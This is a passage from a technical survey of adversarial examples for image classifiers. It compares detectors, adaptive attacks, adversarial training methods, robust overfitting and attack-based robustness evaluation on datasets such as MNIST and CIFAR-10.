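| 10 | 65% | 43% | 54% | 45% |
| 20 | 43% | 43% | 37% | 31% |
| 30 | 43% | 44% | 31% | 32% |
| 40 | 40% | 42% | 49% | 39% |

Even a detector trained at the same κ it was tested on missed most of the confident examples on CIFAR-10. Training on all five values of κ barely helped at high κ and halved the detection rate at κ = 0. The AUC of the matched detectors on CIFAR-10 fell less sharply, from 0.99 to 0.83, so their scores still help somewhat to identify confident examples, but a defender would have to reject more clean images to use them.

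Low confidence did not guarantee detection either. Lu and colleagues also ran EAD, an attack related to CW that penalises the l1 norm as well as the l2 norm. On CIFAR-10, the detection rate for one version of EAD was only 43% at κ = 0, rising to 60% at κ = 10 before falling again. The LID score evidently depends on the shape of the perturbation as well as the confidence.

Confident examples also transfer better between networks, which adds to the problem when the attacker works on a different network from the target. Lu and colleagues made CW examples on another MNIST network and ran them through the target and its detector. At κ = 0, only 0.6% of the examples both fooled the target and escaped detection. The share was 29% at κ = 20 and 61% at κ = 40. This rise came from better transfer, because the detection rate also went up, from 26% to 36%, which on its own would have lowered the share.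 Testing only at κ = 0 would have made the detector look excellent because so few of the examples transferred.

### Training on one confidence level and testing on another

*ML-LOO* tests detectors at several confidence levels. Its own detector first sets each pixel to zero in turn and records how much the predicted class's probability drops. These drops vary more from pixel to pixel for an adversarial example near the decision boundary than for a clean image.

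Model A shows why this works near the boundary and fails beyond it. With two classes, a pixel that shifts the lead by 0.1 logits changes the probability by about 0.1 · p(1 - p), where p is the confidence. The change is 0.025 for FAB's example, 0.00003 for the clean image and 0.0000006 for PGD's example. Large changes therefore reveal FAB's example but not PGD's, whose probability changes even less than the clean image's. To get around this, ML-LOO repeats the measurement on neurons in the middle layers, where the softmax has not shrunk the differences, and combines the results with a logistic regression.

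Four detectors were trained on CIFAR-10 examples of mixed confidence. For CW, κ was drawn at random from the odd numbers between 1 and 29, which gave confidences comparable to those of clean images. For PGD, the l-infinity budget was drawn from 1/255 to 8/255. The detectors were then tested on new examples of mixed, low and high confidence. The low-confidence examples used κ = 0 for CW and a budget of 0.005 for PGD, and the high-confidence examples used κ = 50 and a budget of 0.03. The other detectors in the table are LID, the Mahalanobis distance (how far the activations are from the average of a class) and a combination of kernel density with an uncertainty estimate. The values in the table are AUCs.

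| Detector | CW low | CW mixed | CW high | PGD low | PGD mixed | PGD high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density and uncertainty | 0.623 | 0.620 | 0.829 | 0.606 | 0.753 | 0.834 |
| LID | 0.445 | 0.649 | 0.816 | 0.578 | 0.812 | 0.935 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.641 | 0.640 | 0.966 | 0.578 | 0.813 | 0.962 |
| ML-LOO | 0.711 | 0.840 | 0.988 | 0.767 | 0.953 | 0.996 |

Here the low-confidence examples were the hardest to detect. At a false-positive rate of 5%, ML-LOO detected 94% of the high-confidence CW examples but only 21% of the low-confidence ones. The training set explains this apparent reversal of the earlier results, and neither end of the confidence range is inherently easy or hard for these detectors. LID had an AUC of 0.990 on ordinary CW examples when trained on such examples from the same kind of network, but 0.445, worse than guessing, after mixed training without κ =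 0.

In a further experiment, the authors trained the detectors only on ordinary CW examples and tested them on other attacks. They conclude that all the detectors can also catch unknown attacks. But at a false-positive rate of 5%, the results depend heavily on where the attack stops.

| Attack | Caught by ML-LOO | Caught by LID |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 96% | 96% |
| Boundary Attack | 97% | 99% |
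| JSMA | 91% | 93% |
| PGD | 48% | 35% |
| FGSM | 14% | 17% |

DeepFool, Boundary Attack and JSMA normally produce examples just past the decision boundary, as CW does at κ = 0, while PGD and FGSM use their full perturbation budgets. The experiment did not include FAB, but FAB also ends at the boundary, so these detectors would probably catch it about as often as they catch DeepFool.

### Fooling density and confidence together

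Pang and colleagues combined a kernel-density detector with a new training method. The density of an input is the average, over the training images of the predicted class, of

e^(-‖h_i - h‖² / σ²)

where h and h_i are the last hidden layer's activations for the input and the training image, and σ sets how quickly the influence of a training image fades. An input far from all the training images of its supposed class has a density near zero.

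Density and confidence have different weaknesses. On the standard CIFAR-10 network, density had an AUC of 1.000 against BIM, while confidence had an AUC of 0.000. Against CW, the AUC of density fell from 0.953 for the ordinary version to 0.754 at κ = 10, while that of confidence fell by much more.

The new training method, reverse cross-entropy, uses labels that give the true class a probability of zero and all the other classes equal probabilities. Negating the logits after training produces a normal classifier that gives the wrong classes almost equal probabilities on clean images. If an attack kept these probabilities equal up to the decision boundary, all ten classes would tie there, and the confidence would be 0.10. A detector that forces the attacker to preserve this pattern therefore also lowers the confidence. With this training, the density detector's AUC was 0.982 against ordinary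 CW and 0.918 against CW at κ = 10.

Pang and colleagues then attacked the detector directly, using CW at κ = 0 with an added penalty for examples whose density was below the training images' median. Nearly all the examples on the standard CIFAR-10 network reached that density. On the network with the new training, 12% did not, and the average l2 change rose from about 0.27 to 0.85. These examples still had low confidence, so a simple confidence threshold would have detected them. They also transferred poorly, as expected at κ = 0, with fewer than 15% fooling a second CIFAR-10 network.

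When Pang and colleagues raised κ to 5, no example reached the required density on either network or dataset. They take this as evidence that fooling density and confidence at once is difficult.

The result reflects the attack more than the detector. CW has no limit on the size of the perturbation, so in principle it could turn the image into a real training image of the target class. By definition, half of the training images have at least the median density, and the model must classify many of those confidently as well. Athalye and colleagues point out that when an unlimited attack of this kind fails, the optimiser has got stuck. A working detector also couldn't require the median density, since that would reject about half of the clean images.

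### Abnormally large logits

Very confident examples can be conspicuous too. Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, flag inputs whose top logit is higher than any real image would produce. For each class, they collect the top logits of correctly classified training images and set the limit at

Q3 + k · (Q3 - Q1)

where Q1 and Q3 are the 25th and 75th percentiles. With k = 3, the rule flagged at most 0.07% of genuine images on any of the five networks. Values of k between 2.2 and 4.9, depending on the network, flagged none.

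They then made up to 5,000 targeted examples per dataset with CW and I-FGSM and found the highest logit in each class. The share of the logit range above the limit was 26% on MNIST, 68% on CIFAR-10 and 75% to 89% on ImageNet. Ozbulak and colleagues present these figures as the approximate proportion of adversarial examples detected, but that would be true only if the examples were spread evenly over the range. If the highest logit is 100 and the limit is 25, the figure is 75%, even if every example but one has a logit below 25.

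The rule is meant as a low-compute first check for what they call over-optimised examples. They acknowledge that an attacker can evade it by capping the logit. CW's κ already imposes a similar cap on the top logit's lead over the next, and FAB's examples should pass without adjustment.

A rule that sets a lower limit on confidence and an upper limit on logits must still accept clean images, so it has to leave a wide range between the two limits. On Ullah and Khojasteh's CIFAR-10 network, κ = 14 would give an adversarial example about the same gap between its two largest logits as a typical clean image.

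### Confident but close to the boundary

In 2019, Hu and colleagues published a detector meant to close this gap with two checks. The first adds random noise to the input and requires the prediction to stay nearly the same, which excludes examples on the decision boundary. The second requires that a gradient attack be able to change the label within a small number of steps, which excludes examples far beyond the boundary. Clean images tend to pass both checks because standard networks classify them confidently even though a boundary is close by.

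The noise check overlaps with a confidence threshold. An inequality that Kalita and Singh proved in their 2026 study of perturbation consistency implies that noise can change a label only if it moves the logit vector by at least the lead divided by √2. A tiny movement can change the label of FAB's example on model A, but PGD's example, which has a lead of 12 logits, requires a movement of at least 8.5. Checking whether the label survives small perturbations therefore mainly catches examples that are already close to a tie.

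In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated Hu and colleagues' detector with adversarial examples of intermediate confidence, which stayed misclassified under the detector's noise but were still near the decision boundary. These examples reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector flagged none of them.

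On a linear model, such examples always exist. Moving a clean image straight across the boundary, to a distance of 2r from where it started, produces a mirror image that is as far from the boundary as the original and gives the wrong class the same lead that the true class had. On model A, the mirror image is at a distance of 0.4, within the budget of 0.5, and has a lead of 8 logits. Neither check could distinguish it from the clean image. On model B, it would be at a distance of 0.8, which exceeds the budget.

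Tramèr and colleagues also found a weakness in how the detector measures distance. It counts gradient steps without normalising them. The size of the cross-entropy gradient ranges from about 1 near a tie between classes to 0.00001 or less for a confident prediction, so the number of steps depends on confidence as well as distance. They think the detector would probably have been more effective with the usual normalised steps.

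A detector that Yin and colleagues published in 2020 resisted attacks better. It trains a separate, adversarially robust scoring network for each class and rejects an input if the score for the predicted class is too low. At a false-positive rate of 5%, Tramèr and colleagues' attacks reduced robust accuracy from 55% to 37% for one version and from 30% to 11% for another, which takes its predictions from an ordinary classifier. The original attack on that second version wasted part of its budget raising the scores of several wrong classes. The improved attack changes the classifier's label by a small margin and then raises only the score that the detector checks. Raising the classifier's softmax confidence would also have wasted budget, because the detector does not use it.

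## How the attack shapes adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the classifier itself, whereas a rejection rule only tries to catch its errors. For each small batch of training images, the defender attacks the current network, then updates the weights so that the network gives the attacked images their true labels. The next attack is run on the updated network, so the adversarial examples change as training goes on. The network learns from the images the attack produces, and these are very different for attacks that stop at different distances.

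### The loss of an attacked image

With two classes, the cross-entropy loss of an attacked image is

ln(1 + e^M)

where M is the adversarial margin. On the decision boundary the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. On model A, the hypothetical standard model, PGD's lead of 12 logits at an l2 budget of 0.5 gives a loss of about 12. The loss on the clean image is 0.0003.

PGD's example has 17 times the loss of a boundary example, but this ratio overstates how differently the network learns from them. The weights change in proportion to the gradient of the loss, and the loss rises with M at a rate equal to the wrong class's probability. This rate is 0.5 at the boundary and almost 1 at a lead of 12, so the gradient on the logits is only about twice as large for PGD's example. For the clean image, the rate is only 0.0003. The two attacks also change the network at different places, because PGD's example lies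 far beyond the boundary.

### PGD's examples as the network becomes robust

Mądry and colleagues train on PGD's full-budget examples because these examples approximate the worst case. If even the highest loss within the budget is small, no perturbation within the budget causes an error. As training lowers the slope and moves the boundary outwards, the same attack produces errors with less and less confidence. The table shows one image over a hypothetical training run from model A to the robust model B, with the budget fixed at 0.5.

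| Slope | Boundary distance | Wrong class's lead after PGD | Wrong class's probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (model A) | 0.2 | 12 | 0.99999 | 12.0 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 4 | 0.98 | 4.02 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.73 | 1.31 |
| 5 (model B) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.6 | -0.5 | 0.38 | 0.47 |

PGD at first produces images that the network misclassifies with high confidence, then low-confidence errors, and finally images that the network classifies correctly. An attack that always stops at the decision boundary would produce examples with a loss of 0.69 in every row, provided it could move images as far as 0.6 in the last row.

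Most networks start adversarial training with random weights, so the early part of a real run may not look like model A. But the end of the table is realistic. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained a large CIFAR-10 network with PGD at an l-infinity budget of 8/255 until its robust accuracy on the training images was almost 100%. By then PGD rarely succeeded on those images, so the confidence profile of the network's training examples was nearly empty.

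### Friendly adversarial training

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, proposed training on milder errors. Their rule considers only images within the budget for which the gap between the true label's loss and the lowest loss of any label is at least ρ. From these, it picks the image with the lowest loss on the true label. With cross-entropy, this gap equals the adversarial margin, so ρ sets a minimum margin, as kappa does in CW.

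In practice, training runs PGD and stops it τ steps after the first error. If PGD finds no error, training uses PGD's final image, as in the ordinary method. The paper describes τ times the step size as an approximation to ρ, but how much these extra steps add to the lead also depends on the slope. The next table uses a step size of 0.03.

| Stopping rule | Model A: lead | Model A: loss | Model B: lead | Model B: loss |
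|---|---|---|---|---|
| First error (τ = 0) | 0.4 | 0.91 | 0.1 | 0.74 |
| One more step (τ = 1) | 1.6 | 1.78 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| Three more steps (τ = 3) | 4 | 4.02 | 0.5 | 0.97 |
| Full budget | 12 | 12.0 | 0.5 | 0.97 |

On the robust model, three extra steps use up the budget, so friendly training becomes ordinary PGD training. τ therefore matters most before the network becomes robust.

The argument for stopping early is that full-budget examples land among the clean images of other classes, and the network must then fit both. Zhang, Xu and colleagues looked for this mixing in a small network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes. In the seventh of its eight layers, the activations of the two classes overlapped heavily after 20 steps of PGD, but much less when PGD stopped at the first misclassification. Friendly training also makes the task gradually harder. The average number of PGD steps per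 image rose during training, with small jumps when the learning rate fell at epochs 60 and 90.

They support the rule with an upper bound on the share of images that have an error within the budget. For an image with such an error, their bound uses the lowest loss among the wrong predictions, plus ρ, whereas earlier bounds used the highest. The bound can be tighter because an error counts once, however confident it is. Training on a tighter bound does not guarantee a more robust network.

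On CIFAR-10, friendly training with a budget of 8/255 gave a clean accuracy of 89.3%, compared with 87.3% for ordinary PGD training. Accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was almost the same, at 46.1% for friendly training and 45.8% for ordinary training. Raising the friendly training budget to 16/255 increased accuracy under this attack to 49.9% and lowered clean accuracy to 87.0%. The figures for ordinary training come from another group's paper, so small differences may reflect other details of the training.

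The stopping rule can also be used with TRADES, a training method that adds to the clean loss a penalty for differences between the model's predictions on clean and attacked images. At TRADES's usual penalty weight and a budget of 8/255, the rule raised clean accuracy from 84.9% to 86.6% and slightly lowered accuracy under 20-step PGD, from 56.6% to 56.0%.

The effect of τ fits the mixing argument. Increasing τ steadily lowered clean accuracy, while robust accuracy rose at first and stopped improving at about τ = 2. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training essentially failed with training budgets above 0.06. Friendly training with τ = 3 worked up to about 0.09, and smaller values of τ worked with even larger budgets.

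### Max-margin training

Max-margin adversarial training (MMA) trains on examples at the decision boundary. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, call an image's distance to the boundary its "margin" and aim to increase it for every image. They first run PGD with the budget saved from the last time they trained on that image. They then search along the line from the image through PGD's result for the point where the loss crosses a set value, moving towards the image if PGD succeeded and away from it if PGD failed.

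The network trains on a boundary example if its distance from the clean image is below a cap, d_max. The clean image gets one third of the training weight and the boundary example gets two thirds. Images that the network already misclassifies enter training without an attack.

Ding and colleagues found the gradient of the ordinary logit margin unstable, so they replaced the largest wrong-class logit with a smooth combination of all the wrong-class logits. The new margin is zero exactly when the true class has a probability of 0.5, so every example found at the crossing point has a loss of ln 2, whatever the number of classes. With more than two classes, the network usually still classifies such an example correctly, because the wrong classes share the other half of the probability.

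One argument against a fixed budget is that lowering the loss at the edge of the budget can bring the boundary closer to the image. Suppose model A's boundary is 0.2 from the image. One weight update moves the boundary to 0.22 and changes the slope to 37.5, while another moves the boundary to 0.15 and changes the slope to 30. Both reduce the wrong class's lead at the PGD example from 12 logits to 10.5, so they would be equally good for PGD training. At the old boundary, the first update gives the true class a lead of 0.75 logits and the second gives the wrong class a lead of 1.5, so training on the boundary example would favour the first.

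Ding and colleagues prove more generally that reducing the logit margin at the shortest successful perturbation, with a suitable step size, increases the distance to the decision boundary. Training with a fixed perturbation budget also increases this distance if the budget equals it. If the budget is smaller, training raises a lower bound on the distance. If the budget is larger, training raises only an upper bound, so the boundary may not move.

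To test this, they trained CIFAR-10 networks with l2 attacks and measured the boundary distance of 500 random training images. After PGD training with a budget of 2.5, 37.8% of the images were less than 0.05 from the boundary, compared with 20.4% after MMA training with a cap of 3. PGD training had pushed other images beyond 2.5, so it had mostly helped those that were already fairly far from the boundary. However, the effect should be smaller at the usual budget of 0.5.

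PGD training can fail completely when the budget is very large. With an l-infinity budget of 24/255, the trained network had a clean accuracy of 10.9%, about chance level. Raising the budget gradually over the first 50 epochs brought clean accuracy to 58.4%. MMA training with a cap of 32/255 reached 84.4% clean accuracy and 47.2% accuracy under attack at 8/255.

Dong and colleagues saw a similar failure when they gave the training images random labels. PGD training could not fit these labels under any setting they tried, while TRADES fitted nearly all of them. They attribute the failure to PGD training's unstable gradients, because the worst-case example can change abruptly after each weight update. PGD training converged when they started with the clean loss and gradually shifted to the adversarial loss.

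### Training on DDN's examples

CW with κ = 0 would also produce boundary examples, but it is far too slow for training. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) reports that CW's full search took 1,793 seconds on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. At that rate, attacking all 50,000 training images once would take about 25 hours. The paper's own attack, DDN, took 4.7 seconds on the 1,000 images and found perturbations of about the same average size.

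DDN takes a step along the cross-entropy gradient, then rescales the perturbation to a chosen length. It shortens that length by 5% if the network misclassifies the image and lengthens it by 5% otherwise, and it returns the smallest perturbation it has found that causes an error. On model A, the length can overshoot the boundary by at most 5%, so the loss is between 0.69 and 0.91.

Rony and colleagues train with 100 steps of DDN and shrink any perturbation longer than 1 to that length. If the boundary is farther away than that, the network trains on a perturbed image that it still classifies correctly. They acknowledge that the method has no guarantee like that of worst-case training, and argue only that each update pushes the boundary away from the image. They first trained the CIFAR-10 network on clean images for 200 epochs and used DDN only in the last 30, so this network began adversarial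 training as a standard model.

The network trained with DDN correctly classified 89.0% of clean test images and 67.6% under attack by CW, DeepFool and DDN at an l2 budget of 0.5. Mądry and colleagues' public network scored 87.3% and 56.1%. The comparison favours DDN because Mądry and colleagues trained theirs against l-infinity attacks, while this test used l2.

### What stronger attacks found

Croce and Hein later tested several of these networks with AutoAttack. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of up to 8/255 in l-infinity and 0.5 in l2.

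| Training examples | Norm | Clean | Robust, as first reported | Robust, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-budget PGD (Mądry and colleagues) | l-infinity | 87.1% | 47.0% | 44.0% |
| MMA | l-infinity | 84.4% | 47.2% | 41.4% |
| Full-budget PGD (Engstrom and colleagues, 2019) | l2 | 90.8% | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| DDN | l2 | 89.1% | 67.6% | 66.4% |
| MMA | l2 | 88.0% | 66.2% | 66.1% |

In l-infinity, MMA's small advantage over PGD training turned into a deficit of 2.6 points. The MMA network's accuracy was 50.1% under APGD with cross-entropy, but 41.7% under APGD with the targeted DLR loss. On Mądry and colleagues' network, these two attacks differed by only half a point. Ding and colleagues had looked for hidden weaknesses with a gradient-free attack on 100 test images and found no errors that PGD had missed, but an attack aimed at particular wrong classes found many.

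In l2, the reported values were much more reliable, and the network trained on full-budget PGD had higher clean and robust accuracy. Randomness in the attack does not explain gaps of this size. When *RobustBench* (2020) repeated AutoAttack with four random seeds on four models, the standard deviation of robust accuracy was below 0.02 points. However, the networks may differ in architecture and training details, so the table does not isolate the effect of the training attack. It does not support the idea that boundary examples generally produce more robust networks.

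Croce and Hein did not include friendly training in their comparison. The robust accuracies given above for friendly training were measured with PGD, and the MMA result is a reason to treat small advantages under PGD with caution.

### Confidence-calibrated training

All of these methods train the network to have full confidence in the true class on every attacked image. David Stutz, Matthias Hein and Bernt Schiele argue in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* that this target makes no sense far from the original image, where images within the perturbation budget may belong to another class, and that the network cannot extend it sensibly to perturbations larger than the budget. Their method trains the network to become less confident as the perturbation grows, so that a confidence threshold can reject attacked images.

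The training attack has to match that threshold, so Stutz and colleagues use PGD-Conf, which maximises the probability of the most likely wrong class. It takes a step only if the step raises that probability, and otherwise shrinks the step size. It also uses momentum and returns the best image from the run.

The label then depends on how far the attack has moved the image. With K classes, an l-infinity budget epsilon and a perturbation δ, the network trains towards the probabilities

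λ · (true label) + (1 - λ) · (1/K for every class), with λ = (1 - ‖δ‖/epsilon)^ρ

The true label here has a probability of 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The exponent ρ, unrelated to the ρ in friendly training, is 10 in the experiments. With ten classes and a perturbation a tenth as large as the budget, λ is 0.9^10 = 0.349, so the true class's target is 0.349 + 0.651/10 = 0.414 and each wrong class gets 0.065.

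| Perturbation, as a share of the budget | Target for the true class | Lead of the true class in logits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | unlimited |
| 0.05 | 0.639 | 2.77 |
| 0.1 | 0.414 | 1.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.101 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0 |

A network that fits these targets loses nearly all of its lead in the first half of the budget and stays undecided after that, whereas model B's margin rises slowly and steadily. At the edge of the budget, the loss penalizes even correct predictions if they are confident. Giving the true class a probability of 0.9 and splitting the rest evenly results in a loss of 4.06, compared with 2.30 for equal probabilities. Half of each batch consists of clean images with ordinary labels, which keeps the network confident on clean images.

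Stutz and colleagues show the benefit of fading labels in a small example with two points exactly epsilon apart and in different classes. Ordinary adversarial training requires confidence in both classes at the same place, so even the best classifier misclassifies the rarer point. If that point accounts for 30% of the data, the error is 30%. With fading labels, the best classifier gets both points right.

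The tests used a threshold that rejects at most 1% of correctly classified clean images. The error rate counts only errors that pass the threshold, as a share of the images that an attacker can get past it. Each result combines the worst outcomes of up to seven attacks with many restarts. "Ordinary" in the table means PGD training with the same half-and-half batches, tested with the same kind of threshold. Both methods used only l-infinity attacks in training, with a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on the other two datasets.

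| Dataset and training | Clean | l-infinity, training budget | l-infinity, larger | l2 | l1 | l0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.0% | 1.7% | 100.0% | 81.5% | 24.6% | 23.9% |
| MNIST, fading labels | 0.1% | 7.4% | 11.9% | 0.3% | 1.8% | 14.8% |
| SVHN, ordinary | 2.5% | 56.0% | 88.4% | 99.4% | 99.5% | 73.6% |
| SVHN, fading labels | 2.1% | 39.1% | 53.1% | 29.0% | 31.7% | 3.5% |
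| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 15.5% | 62.7% | 93.7% | 98.4% | 98.4% | 74.4% |
| CIFAR-10, fading labels | 6.7% | 68.4% | 92.4% | 52.2% | 58.8% | 23.0% |

The larger l-infinity budgets were 0.4 on MNIST and 0.06 on the other datasets, and the l2 budgets were 3 and 2 respectively. Errors under the unseen norms fell on all three datasets, often substantially. But on CIFAR-10, fading labels did slightly worse than ordinary training at the training budget and almost as badly at twice that budget. No training example lies beyond the budget, so success at larger budgets depends on the network's uncertainty extending outwards, which on CIFAR-10 it evidently did not do in every direction. TRADES, with a network about ten times as large, had errors of 43.5% and 81.0% at those two budgets but 70.9% in l2.

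Networks with fading labels are also harder to test. On SVHN, the best single run of any attack found accepted errors on 23.6% of images, while all runs together found them on 39.1%. For ordinary training, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. A test with only one run would have made fading labels look much better than they are.

The method relies on rejecting low-confidence inputs. Near the edge of the budget, the training targets give the true class only slightly more probability than the other classes, so a tiny change to the input should be enough to change the predicted label. FAB would probably find errors close to most images, but the confidence threshold would reject nearly all of these errors.

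### Robust overfitting

Long adversarial training often causes robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but falls on the test images after the first cut in the learning rate. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) shows that this is worse when training uses large perturbation budgets than when it uses 2/255. Robust overfitting can go unnoticed if only clean accuracy is measured. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) followed test images that were robust at the network's best epoch but not at its last. At the last epoch, the network still classified the clean versions correctly, but small perturbations could now change its prediction.

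Researchers disagree about which training examples cause robust overfitting. In *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) attribute it to examples with a low loss. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with l-infinity budgets from 0 to 10/255. At small budgets, the networks did not overfit and most attacked images had a low loss. At large budgets, some attacked images had a low loss and others had a high loss.

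Yu and colleagues then removed examples by loss at 8/255. Removing high-loss examples from about epoch 100 onward did not prevent overfitting, but removing low-loss examples from the start did. Most of the harm came from examples whose loss had dropped into the low range after epoch 100. They suggest that the attack had become too weak against the network on these images, as in the last row of the table for the invented training run.

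Yu and colleagues kept the low-loss examples in training but raised their loss, using a minimum of 1.5 on CIFAR-10. With two classes, a loss of 1.5 means that the wrong class's logit is 1.25 higher than the correct class's, so a "low-loss" example may already fool the network. By this standard, DDN's examples on models A and B would all be low-loss. Yu and colleagues tried two ways of raising the loss, either multiplying it up to the minimum or perturbing the network's weights in the direction that increases it.

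| Training | 20-step PGD, best epoch | 20-step PGD, last epoch | AutoAttack, best epoch | AutoAttack, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.3% | 44.4% | 48.0% | 42.1% |
| Loss multiplied | 56.9% | 56.9% | 28.1% | 26.9% |
| Weights perturbed | 58.5% | 57.7% | 50.7% | 50.3% |

Multiplying the loss raises robust accuracy under PGD by almost five points and seems to cure overfitting, but AutoAttack finds errors on about half of the images that the network classified correctly under PGD. Yu and colleagues attribute this to a known weakness of such training to attacks that rescale the logits. Because the network's robust accuracy is only 28%, the fact that it loses just one more point is weak evidence about the cause of overfitting. Perturbing the weights provides better evidence because the improvement holds under both attacks.

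The opposing view is that hard examples cause the overfitting. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) ranks training images by difficulty and concludes that training the network to fit the hardest ones harms generalisation. It also proves, for certain models, that this harm grows with the perturbation budget, and finds that the successful remedies all avoid fitting hard examples. *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* (2021) removed the training images it rated lowest in quality. On CIFAR-10, overfitting disappeared once about 30% of the images were removed for PGD training and 50% for TRADES. Removing images at random did not help, so the smaller training set was not the reason.

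Dong and colleagues suggest a mechanism for the overfitting. Some images lie naturally close to the boundary, so a low confidence may be appropriate for their attacked versions. A label that gives the true class a probability of 1 is then partly wrong, and the network can fit it only by memorising the image. In their experiments, a penalty on overconfident predictions removed most of the overfitting. Fading labels use a similar idea, but they depend on the size of the perturbation and not on the image.

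These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a hard image can have a low loss late in training, once the network has memorised it. The examples that Yu and colleagues found most harmful had moved from a higher loss to a low one, as they would if the network had memorised them. But if hard images alone caused the harm, removing the high-loss examples around epoch 100 should have helped more than it did. An experimenter could distinguish between the accounts by recording each image's loss throughout training, then comparing the effect of removing images that were always easy with that of removing images that became easy late.

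Adversarial examples with a very high or very low loss can both harm fast adversarial training, which saves time by using a one-step attack. In this setting, robustness can collapse suddenly while clean accuracy barely changes. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) finds that the high-loss examples make training unstable, while the low-loss ones teach the network little more than random noise would. Discarding too many of either kind also lowers accuracy, because too few examples remain.

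### Choosing which images to attack

Recent work uses the margin to save computation. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) runs PGD on only part of each batch and favours images near a tie between classes. Each image's chance of selection is proportional to

1 / (|lead of the true class| + a small constant)

An image with a lead of 0.5 logits is therefore about 16 times as likely to be chosen as one with a lead of 8. Because the rule uses the absolute value of the lead, it also gives a low probability to images that the network gets badly wrong. This may limit how much the network memorises hard examples.

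The rule treats a small lead as a sign that the boundary is close, but the distance also depends on the slope. The rule would pick an image like model A's a quarter as often as one like model B's, even though model A's image is half as far from the boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues found that, within a robust model, images with smaller leads are usually closer to the boundary, so the rule may work better late in training, when the model is more robust, than at the start.

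The approach also conflicts with evidence from Dong and colleagues, who consider images near the decision boundary the most likely to have misleading labels. Concentrating attacks on these images saves time but could increase robust overfitting, so a fair test should include robust accuracy at both the best and last epochs.

*Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) lists three scores that earlier methods used to rank images: the logit margin, the cross-entropy loss and the entropy of the predicted probabilities. With two classes, all three depend only on the margin at the image itself, so two images with the same margin get the same scores even if the margin changes faster around one than the other. The paper proposes selecting images by local stability instead, which accounts for how the network behaves around each image.

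## What each kind of attack measures in a robustness test

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may change them by up to a given budget. An error with a confidence of 0.51 counts the same as one with a confidence of 0.9999, so a minimum-norm attack and a fixed-budget attack can give the same robust accuracy with very different adversarial examples. In practice the two figures often differ because real attacks fail to find some errors, and researchers have disagreed about which kind of attack belongs in a security test.

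### Why perfect attacks would agree

A perfect minimum-norm attack finds the boundary distance r of every image. *Adversarial Frontiers* defines robust accuracy at a budget epsilon as the share of images with r greater than epsilon. A perfect fixed-budget attack finds the largest adversarial margin within epsilon, which is positive if r is smaller than epsilon and negative if r is larger. The two attacks therefore succeed on the same images, except where r equals epsilon.

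The table shows five images on a two-class linear model with the same slope as model A, 40 logits per unit, under an l2 budget of 0.5.

| Boundary distance | Minimum-norm attack: confidence | Fixed-budget attack: lead | Fixed-budget attack: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 16 | 0.9999999 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 12 | 0.99999 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 8 | 0.9997 |
| 0.45 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 0.6 | over budget | -4 | no error |

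Both attacks succeed on four of the five images, so both report a robust accuracy of 20%.

The argument holds only if the loss is highest on an error whenever one exists. The logit margin meets this condition, as Croce and Hein point out, but cross-entropy with more than two classes does not. The tester must also count every error, even if its lead is smaller than the attack requested. CW with κ = 5 reaches its requested lead within the budget on only three of the images, so a tester who ignored smaller leads would report 40%.

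The equivalence still holds under a stricter definition of success, as long as both attacks use that definition. The next table gives the robust accuracy on the same five images when an error counts only if the wrong class leads by a minimum amount.

| Required lead | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 20% |
| 5 logits | 80% | 40% |
| 10 logits | 100% | 60% |

A tester can fill in the right-hand column from one perfect fixed-budget run at 0.5 by comparing each image's largest lead with any requirement. One perfect minimum-norm run is enough for the top row, because the tester can compare each boundary distance with any budget. A fixed-budget attack therefore gives more information about confidence than a minimum-norm attack, which gives more about distance.

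### Why real attacks disagree

In practice, a minimum-norm attack may return a distance larger than r, and a fixed-budget attack may fail to reach the largest margin. Either failure makes the model look more robust than it is. If two attacks disagree and their examples are valid, the lower robust accuracy is closer to the true value. Combining the attacks gives an even better estimate.

Targeted FAB and APGD with the targeted DLR loss give similar robust accuracies on most networks. Croce and Hein tested both attacks on 25 CIFAR-10 networks at an l-infinity budget of 8/255, and the results differed by less than one percentage point on 20 of them. APGD was stronger on 20 of the 25 networks and FAB on four. The difference can be extreme on some networks, as the last three rows of this table show.

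| CIFAR-10 network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | Targeted FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Engstrom and colleagues (l2) | 69.6% | 69.2% | 69.5% | 80.9% | 69.2% |
| Pang and colleagues, 2020 | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
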